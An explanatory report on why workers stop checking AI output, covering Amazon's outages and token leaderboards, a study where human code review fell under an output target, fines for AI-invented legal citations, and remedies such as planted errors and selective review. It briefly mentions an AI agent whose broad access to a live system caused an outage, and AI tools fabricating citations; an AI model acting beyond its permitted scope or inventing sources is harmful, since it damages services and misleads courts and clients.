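The incident that Amazon does acknowledge is a case of over-reliance, because the engineer accepted incorrect AI advice. An outdated wiki could also have misled an engineer who read it directly, but she might have noticed that the page was old. An AI tool's answer may not show how old its source is. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether the engineer involved had reason to doubt the advice, how long a check would have taken or whether a target had influenced her.

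Accounts differ most sharply on what Amazon did next. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that Treadwell's note requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and many other outlets repeated this. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

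Amazon did tighten its procedures. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents about a temporary programme to add "controlled friction" to software changes on roughly 335 critical retail systems, such as those for orders and payments. If the extra steps applied to all changes on those systems, Amazon could have introduced them without making a rule about AI, which might explain part of the disagreement. But the published accounts don't settle whether the rule in Treadwell's note ever took effect, so the rule is weak evidence that Amazon privately blamed AI.

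### The leaderboards

Fortune (2026) cites a 12 May Financial Times report that Amazon employees were giving AI trivial tasks to increase their token counts and climb an internal leaderboard. Some used MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code and work with Slack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

Amazon closed the leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* takes the date from a Business Insider report that an Amazon spokesperson confirmed. Treadwell told staff not to use AI just for the sake of using it. Employees had built KiroRank, as employees at Meta had built theirs. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that Amazon said KiroRank had been a trial version and never a formal or approved tool.

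Amazon also told staff that AI usage wouldn't affect their evaluations, according to Value the Markets' *Amazon's AI Tool Engagement Highlights Goodhart's Law*, a weak source. If so, employees inflated their usage without any formal reward. They may have enjoyed the competition or doubted the promise.

The leaderboard is a poor explanation for the outages. Reports of workers gaming it appeared two months after the retail incidents and five months after the Cost Explorer incident, and Value the Markets calls the leaderboards relatively recent. An agent that can deploy code could do damage even if its user only wanted to raise a score, but the reports describe computing wasted on pointless tasks, not broken services.

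Tilo reports that Amazon has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, but it could also do more to discourage checking, because an engineer can raise it only by putting AI-written code to use.

### Both halves of the October memo

Amazon published a memo to its engineers about their role on 27 October 2026. The memo had circulated internally in September, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. Terkowitz (2026) introduces it in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* as the work of senior engineers from across the company.

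The engineers explain that Amazon would rather judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but these take time to appear and are hard to measure. So in some cases it had used token counts, adoption of AI tools, or numbers of code changes and reviews. The engineers call these measures "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". They warn that treating the measures as targets could raise costs and make software more complex.

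Headlines focused on that admission, but in the next paragraph the engineers write that the usage measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that they expect this to continue for some time. Their reasons are that the teams that have embraced AI most are delivering more, and that teams and individuals who aren't adopting it, or aren't increasing their output, are falling behind. They conclude that it is appropriate to use the measures "with care and judgement" when thinking about one's career or an organisation's performance, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, also reports.

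Token counts could identify productive teams as long as nobody tries to raise them, and then become useless once people do, because a team can use more tokens without getting more done.

AI may also not be the cause of the correlation, since a team of capable, enthusiastic engineers might both adopt AI early and deliver more than others even without it. The outputs also seem to measure mainly delivery, so a team that released twice as much by reviewing half as carefully would strengthen the correlation until the faults in its work appeared.

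Managers are to find out why the tenth of teams that use AI least use so little, and whether the tenth that use it most deliver more. If an engineer's work doesn't benefit from AI, that is "a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document the reasons. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) observes that this puts engineers in an awkward position, because they now know the measure is disconnected from what matters but will still be asked to explain a low score. Tilo notes that it is unclear from the memo whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions.

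Business Today reports that Marc Brooker, an AWS vice-president, told CNBC the company looks at a different measure, "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live systems. Counting only successful changes gives engineers some reason to check their work, if failures appear soon enough to affect the count.

### Other explanations for the outages

Amazon cut staff while it promoted AI. It began laying off thousands in late 2025 and cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica reports that several engineers said they handled more urgent incidents each day after the cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts made outages more frequent. A smaller team has fewer people to review changes, and it loses some who knew which wiki pages were out of date.

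The remaining engineers may also have had more to do. In May 2025, well before the outages, three Amazon engineers told the New York Times that managers had raised output goals and shortened deadlines over the previous year. One said his team had shrunk by about half but still had to produce as much code, Landymore reports in *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark*. Jacobs reports in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line* that using AI was officially optional, but engineers said they needed it to meet output goals that affected their performance reviews. Amazon responded that it regularly reviews whether its teams have enough staff.

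Workload and layoffs can partly result from belief in AI. If a manager halves a team because she expects AI to make up the difference, and it doesn't, the engineers who remain will skip checks for lack of time, even if they distrust AI. The manager's over-trust would then have caused the neglect, and warning the engineers about AI's mistakes wouldn't help. The engineers' accounts are consistent with this, though they don't show that it happened before any particular outage.

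Broad permissions are a third explanation, and the one Amazon gives for the December outage. They are dangerous with or without a usage target. Large failures also happen for older reasons. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo. Engadget describes that outage as more serious than the later ones.

Counting the incidents that involved AI also reveals little about whether AI makes changes riskier. Suppose the outages Amazon discussed were the four that Fortune counted, and one involved AI. If half of all changes to the site involved AI and AI didn't affect the risk, there would be a 31% chance of one or no AI-related outages among the four. If AI doubled the risk of each change, the chance would still be 11%. One AI-related outage in four is therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless and doesn't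 suggest that it is dangerous.

Amazon could test the claim with its own records. It investigates incidents through a formal process called Correction of Error. Some of its teams were aiming for three times their former output and others for ten times. An analyst could compare serious incidents per thousand changes in both groups, before and after the company set the goals. If the rate rose more in the teams with the higher goal, that would suggest that the pressure did harm. The analyst would have to allow for staff cuts, and for the possibility that Amazon gave the higher goal to its best teams. Without a comparison like this, nobody can say how many outages Amazon would have had with the same tools and staff but no targets.

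### A company that doubled its output of code

The best available record of a company under such a target comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a smaller business software company that shared its internal data on condition of anonymity. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, which he would measure by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in the shared code, and merging means accepting it.

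This was a target for output, so it resembles Amazon's goal of faster releases more than its goal for weekly use. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The new code may still have been longer than it needed to be, and He and colleagues couldn't measure its value.

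They also couldn't separate the effect of the target from anything else that changed across the company at that time, because the company announced the target to everyone on the same day. Instead, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising with use. Their main estimate of the total gain is 46%, well below the raw doubling. The shift at the date of the announcement was small.

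Developers who adopted AI early were nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues before they started using it. For the same reason, Amazon's engineers could find a strong correlation between AI use and output even if AI had added little.

Human review didn't keep up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to every 100 pull requests at the start gives a rough idea of what happened, if the shares and the total changed over about the same period:

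| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

By this calculation, reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Automated review filled much of the gap. AI reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end, and late in the period the company began to approve some changes automatically. Whether this was careless depends on how well the AI reviewers find faults and how much harm a missed fault would do, neither of which the study measures.

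The reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI too much. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those that the company labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to a decision. Over-trust would more likely have led to quick approvals. The fall in human review seems more likely to have come from too much code for too few reviewers, and from the company's decision to send much of it elsewhere.

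Shopify has had a related problem. Its chief executive, who had told employees he expected them all to use AI, complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", which Osmonbekov explains are AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. Here too, the people who produce the work save time while leaving others to check it.

Code written with AI may get less review partly because of who uses AI most, and not only because of AI itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests with a formal human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower when there were signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. A group the study calls "fleet operators" had review rates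 below 30% in the full data. But in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, only about half of these people's pull requests were already being reviewed, compared with about 80% of pull requests in general.

### What revert rates can miss

At He and colleagues' company, reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect them to rise if less human review had let many more bad changes through. The merge rate also stayed fairly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%. Once the researchers had allowed for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change than to open a new feature.

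He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it does count against the most alarming predictions. They don't conclude that quality held up, because many defects and incidents don't lead to a revert or a quick fix.

Mistakes can increase even as their share of the work falls, as with the bank analyst who wrote three times as many reports. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers estimate that each developer submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests as without AI, and 1.4 times as many reverts. Bug fixes grew more, to 2.6 times their former number. The researchers couldn't tell how many of these fixes were for old faults and how many were for faults in the new code.

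A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and trace it to a particular change. When fewer people read the code, a subtle fault may stay hidden for longer, so weaker checking can temporarily lower the revert rate. By the time somebody finds the fault, later changes may depend on the faulty one, and writing a correction can be easier than undoing the change. That correction counts as a bug fix, but the researchers' test for quick fixes covered only those that the same author opened in the same repository within two weeks.

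Revert rates also don't measure severity. A misspelt label and a fault that closes an online shop for six hours each count as one revert. If the company had made one very expensive mistake instead of 20 small ones, its revert rate would have improved.

A study of pull requests might also have missed two of Amazon's incidents, because neither necessarily involved a merged code change that anyone could revert. The December disruption came from an agent's access to a live system, and one of the March outages came from advice that an engineer followed.

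Some problems never cause an incident. In February 2026, a team in Amazon's retail business warned in an internal memo that "AI is making our tool duplication problem worse", according to OraCore's *Amazon’s AI push is creating internal duplication*, which retells a Business Insider report. Teams were building overlapping tools faster than anyone was clearing them up. Each tool may work well, giving nobody a reason to revert it, but the company has to maintain them all.

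## What makes workers check again

A remedy for unchecked AI work has to address the reason people don't check. If a bank publishes its AI system's error rate, an analyst who thought the system's drafts were almost always right may start reading them, but one who already knew the rate and had no time to read probably won't.

### Making one person answerable

Workers who skip checks because nobody asks about them may start checking again if someone asks. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of whom worked in retail. Each participant played an employee who had to review AI output and decide whether to use it.

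The researchers told one group to verify the AI's work thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the other group that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the work. Then they asked everyone how accountable they felt and scored their complacency, meaning how much they neglected to check.

| Task | Error in the AI's work | Average accountability rating, strict and lax groups | Rise in complacency for each point less accountable |
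|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | False opening hours and shipping offer | 6.07 and 5.63 | 0.30 |
| Customer feedback report | Praise for colours that no customer had mentioned | 6.03 and 4.87 | 0.20 |
| Car dealer's email | Online-only offer extended to the showroom | 6.32 and 3.56 | 0.29 |
| Refund request | Missing charger left out | 5.63 and 4.75 | 0.16 |
| Clinic schedule | Doctor's break left out | 6.04 and 3.66 | 0.14 |
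| Warranty letter | Fault blamed on the customer's power supply | 5.96 and 5.14 | 0.31 |

In the first three experiments, each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the false work by 1.4 to 1.75. But people can also read a false post carefully, miss the error and accept it, so acceptance is only an indirect measure of checking.

The instructions themselves may have had little effect. In the social media experiment, the two groups' accountability ratings differed by only 0.44 points. Based on the paper's coefficients, a gap that size would raise the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 7% through complacency. In the car dealer experiment, where the gap was 2.76 points, the same calculation gives about 32%.

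Le and Kunz's analysis also appears to measure accountability by how accountable people said they felt, rather than by which group they were in. A conscientious person may both feel accountable and check carefully, whatever the instructions were. Comparing how often each group accepted the false work would be more convincing, but the published regressions don't do this. The instructions also differed in two ways. The lax group was told both that no manager would look and that a basic check would do, so some of its members may simply have done what they were told.

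In a blog article about the research, Kunz and Le write that the main driver of complacency is "not overconfidence in AI" but a lack of accountability for monitoring. Their paper supports the claim about accountability better than the claim about overconfidence. In the car dealer experiment, people who felt less accountable were more complacent but didn't defer more to the AI's supposed expertise. Such deference is close to what over-trust means here. However, the difference between the accountability and deference routes to accepting the false email narrowly missed statistical significance. Trust also seems to matter, because in the refund and clinic experiments a one-point rise in deference went with roughly twice as large a rise in complacency as a one-point fall in accountability.

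Two other results bear on how an employer might assign responsibility. Feeling unaccountable was most strongly linked to complacency when people had both a complicated procedure to follow and several urgent tasks, so busy staff may need clear responsibility most, though it won't give them more time. Complacent participants were also less willing to oversee the AI's output when they believed their work depended on a team, but not when they believed they worked alone, which is a reason to name one person for each check.

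Making someone answerable takes time. If an analyst spends five minutes noting which figures she compared with the company's accounts, and her manager spends five minutes reading the note, they spend more than three hours a week on 20 reports. It can also become a formality. The manager may stop reading the notes, and the analyst may copy last week's or have AI write them. A senior engineer's signature, as in the approval rule that Amazon denies introducing, is also a formality if the engineer has no time to read the change.

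The warranty experiment suggests that judging workers on results could guard against this. When participants believed the company would judge them on following its procedure, the more complacent ones were more inclined to accept wrong output. That link disappeared when they believed it would judge them on the result. But a bank can't judge its analysts by results alone, because it may not learn for years that a loan report was wrong, and most unread reports turn out fine.

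### Fines for invented citations

Lawyers are already personally responsible for what they file in court, and judges can punish those who cite cases that don't exist. Yet courts keep finding citations that AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and it doesn't cover fake citations that no court discussed.

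The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the 1,492 entries from the United States, 587 involved lawyers and 885 involved people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

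One of those lawyers defended a company in a trademark dispute in New York. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited in one brief did not exist. By his own account, he found cases through an internet search and ran the brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then filed another brief that cited one more invented case.

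In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, which lost without a trial. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the fake citations.

Over-trust can't easily explain the later filings, because by then he knew that AI had misled him. The judge found that he knew the citations were unfounded or consciously avoided finding out. Courts, like employers, can't take more from people than they have, and she had reduced the fees by 10%, largely because he worked alone and had limited means.

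Most penalties are much smaller. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a sum of more than a dollar, and the median sum is $3,000. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to check every citation in a brief, and values that time at $600. If she treats $3,000 as the typical penalty and 27% as her chance of having to pay if caught, being caught costs her about $800 on average. The fine alone would justify the two hours only if she expected a court to catch her about three times in four. But she may have far more to lose in clients and reputation, and 116 of the entries record a professional sanction.

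heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) reports that penalties are becoming harsher, with an Oregon lawyer ordered to pay over $100,000. But they may also be becoming rarer. Langham (2026), using Charlotin's data, counts 97 monetary sanctions in 524 US cases in 2025 and 58 in 668 cases in the first seven months of 2026. That is a fall from 19% to 9%, though some of the newer cases may still lead to a fine. In Canada, 77% of 250 proceedings ended in a warning or no recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

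A rising count of briefs caught citing invented cases doesn't show that sanctions fail. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% cite an invented case, and courts notice half of those. A database of such briefs gains 100 entries. The next year lawyers file 40,000, 1% cite an invented case, and courts notice three-quarters of those. The database gains 300 entries, even though the error rate has halved.

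*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This decline does not show that sanctions work, either. Lawyers may have started checking, but AI systems may also have invented fewer citations, or judges may have tired of writing about them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly sample briefs from courts with strict and lenient penalties, before and after the penalties changed, and look up every citation.

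Penalties also require someone else to do the checking that the lawyer skipped. In the New York case, the opposing lawyer did it, and the National Law Review suggests that paying for this work may encourage others to check AI-generated filings. That could help catch more errors without taking up judges' time, at least when the other side can afford a lawyer.

Some courts want lawyers to confirm in advance that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. The rule may remind a lawyer who forgot to check, and make it harder for her to plead ignorance later. But it could easily become a formality, because she can add the statement to every brief without opening a single case.

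### When the firm pays

Sometimes the employer bears the loss. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would refund part of its fee under an A$440,000 contract for a report on the country's welfare system. A university researcher had noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist and quoted words a judge had never written. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used generative AI. The government department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

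A refund gives a firm a reason to pay for checking, while a fine on one employee may not. But the refund can't exceed the fee, and a client could lose much more than that by acting on a false report. The client also has to notice the errors, and in Deloitte's case an outsider found them. Deloitte's refund doesn't show whether its staff now check more.

Deloitte had already published a framework for trustworthy AI, which Le and Kunz recommend as an example of how to make employees accountable, but the Australian report still contained invented references. A firm can have a good policy while the people writing its reports have no time to follow it, or while no one checks whether they did.

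### Planting errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up each search sooner.

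This matters for AI because better systems make fewer errors. A reviewer might miss a wrong figure in a good system's drafts that they would notice in a bad system's. Hall told American Banker that when bank staff check something every day and nothing is wrong, "your brain will tune out."

However, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many of these misses were hasty responses. People had seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key, and they could often catch the mistake if the researchers let them correct it. A bank analyst can turn back a page, so she may do better than the volunteers. Reading a report is different from scanning a picture, so Wolfe and colleagues' percentages don't directly apply to it.

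Because real threats are rare, airports use software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. If the screener reports the threat, the system reveals that it was artificial. If she misses it, the system alerts her. She therefore sees threats more often than passengers carry them and learns from her misses, and her employer can use the recorded results to judge how well she searches.

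A bank could do the same with AI-drafted reports by changing a few figures before an analyst reviews them. An analyst who over-trusts the system would discover that she had missed an error, and one who skips checks to save effort would know that her manager could find out.

Planting errors would also avoid the rising bonus that employers need to offer as AI errors become rarer, which is why Yin and colleagues proposed it. If a check costs the analyst $5 in effort, as in the earlier example, and the bank plants an error in one report in 20, a bonus of $100 for each planted error she finds covers her effort, however rare real errors become. She has to check every report because she can't tell which ones contain a planted error.

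Leigh Coney, a consultant, also recommends planting errors in AI output, sharing the results anonymously with the team, and asking reviewers how confident they are. He says a reviewer with high confidence and low accuracy has probably become complacent. American Banker reported this as his advice, not as the result of a trial.

Researchers, including Wiles and colleagues and later Le and Kunz, have planted errors in AI output mainly to measure whether people check it. Neither study tested whether regular planted errors help people find real ones later. Shaw and Nave came closest. In their study, people who learned after each puzzle whether they were right rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, but they also earned bonuses, and the AI was wrong about half the time.

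Planting errors costs money and risks leaving some in the finished reports, because someone has to write plausible mistakes and then remove every one. If a bank plants 500 errors a year and fails to remove one in a hundred, it adds five errors to its reports. If it produces 10,000 reports a year and one in 1,000 has a real error, there were only ten real errors to catch, so careless removal could cancel much of the benefit.

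Reviewers may also learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones. If the bank always changes a number in a table, an analyst can earn her bonus by checking tables and skipping the text. And she may relax once she has found the planted error in a report, though a real one could be on the next page.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

People can check more carefully if they have less to check. In selective review, a person examines only the outputs for which the AI system's confidence is low.

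Suppose a bank has 1,000 AI-drafted loan reports, 20 of which contain a serious error. A reading takes half an hour and catches half of the errors in the reports an analyst reads. What the bank gains by reading only 200 depends on whether the system's doubts fall on the right ones:

| Reports that people read | Hours | Errors in those reports | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 10 |
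| 200 doubtful ones, if the system's confidence is informative | 100 | 16 | 8 |
| 200 doubtful ones, if its confidence is no better than chance | 100 | 4 | 2 |

If the system's confidence helps predict its errors, the bank saves four-fifths of the time and catches eight errors instead of ten. Errors are also four times as common in the reports people read, which may help them stay alert. But if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the bank has only stopped checking most of its reports.

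In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. Most of the gain came from dividing the work this way, and showing people the probabilities for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. This fits how participants responded to confident ratings: they checked less and still overruled the AI too often.

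But the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities until they matched how often statements were true. A bank would have to do the same for its loan reports, because it can't rely on how certain the text sounds. The New York lawyer also used AI to check whether his brief was sound, and 14 invented cases remained after three rounds of checking.

The bank would have to keep reading some of the confident reports to find out whether its filter still works. In the example, the 800 reports that nobody reads contain four errors, or one in 200. If the bank read 50 of them at random and found no errors, that would prove little, because there is a 77% chance that a sample of 50 contains none, and the bank would catch only half of any it did contain.

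Selective review can also be careless even when the system's confidence is accurate. If an error could cost $500,000, reading one of the 800 reports the system is confident about is still worth $1,250 on average, far more than half an hour of an analyst's time costs. The bank has to base the cut-off on both the cost and the likelihood of an error.

But a manager whose analysts fall behind can easily lower the cut-off until the queue of doubtful reports disappears, and the bank can still say that a person reviews every doubtful case.

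### Training and warnings

If workers over-trust AI because they don't know how it fails, training should help. Le and Kunz cite a 2019 study by Banker and Khetani in which people followed an algorithm's recommendations even when these were inferior, and education made them less likely to do so. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

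In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions and estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and answered again. They tested three ways of discouraging over-reliance, including a disclaimer. These made people follow the AI less, but generally didn't make them better at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. A disclaimer may therefore replace some over-trust with distrust.

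AI errors can mislead people even after substantial training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Every doctor had taken the training, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

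Payment may not be enough either. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, paying people who had AI advice raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%. People without AI reached 27%. If the participants had only lacked motivation, the money should have closed more of that gap.

Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers' fake citations have persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. But there might have been more without these warnings, and no one randomly assigned lawyers to the courses, so the courses' effect is hard to judge.

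The content of training may matter more than whether people take it. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues watched often checked something, but not what would have exposed the fault. Another reminder that AI makes mistakes might not have changed that, but showing them which test to run could have. The equivalent for a lawyer is to open each case and read it. Checking a loan report is harder, because an analyst has to know which figures matter and where they came from.

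Training also uses time that people could spend checking. If a bank trains 100 analysts for 20 hours each, that takes 2,000 hours, enough for 4,000 half-hour readings of loan reports. The course becomes a formality if the bank records who finished it but never tests whether they find more errors afterwards. A disclaimer under every draft takes almost no time to add, but the analyst sees the same words under all 50 reports, including the one with the wrong figure.
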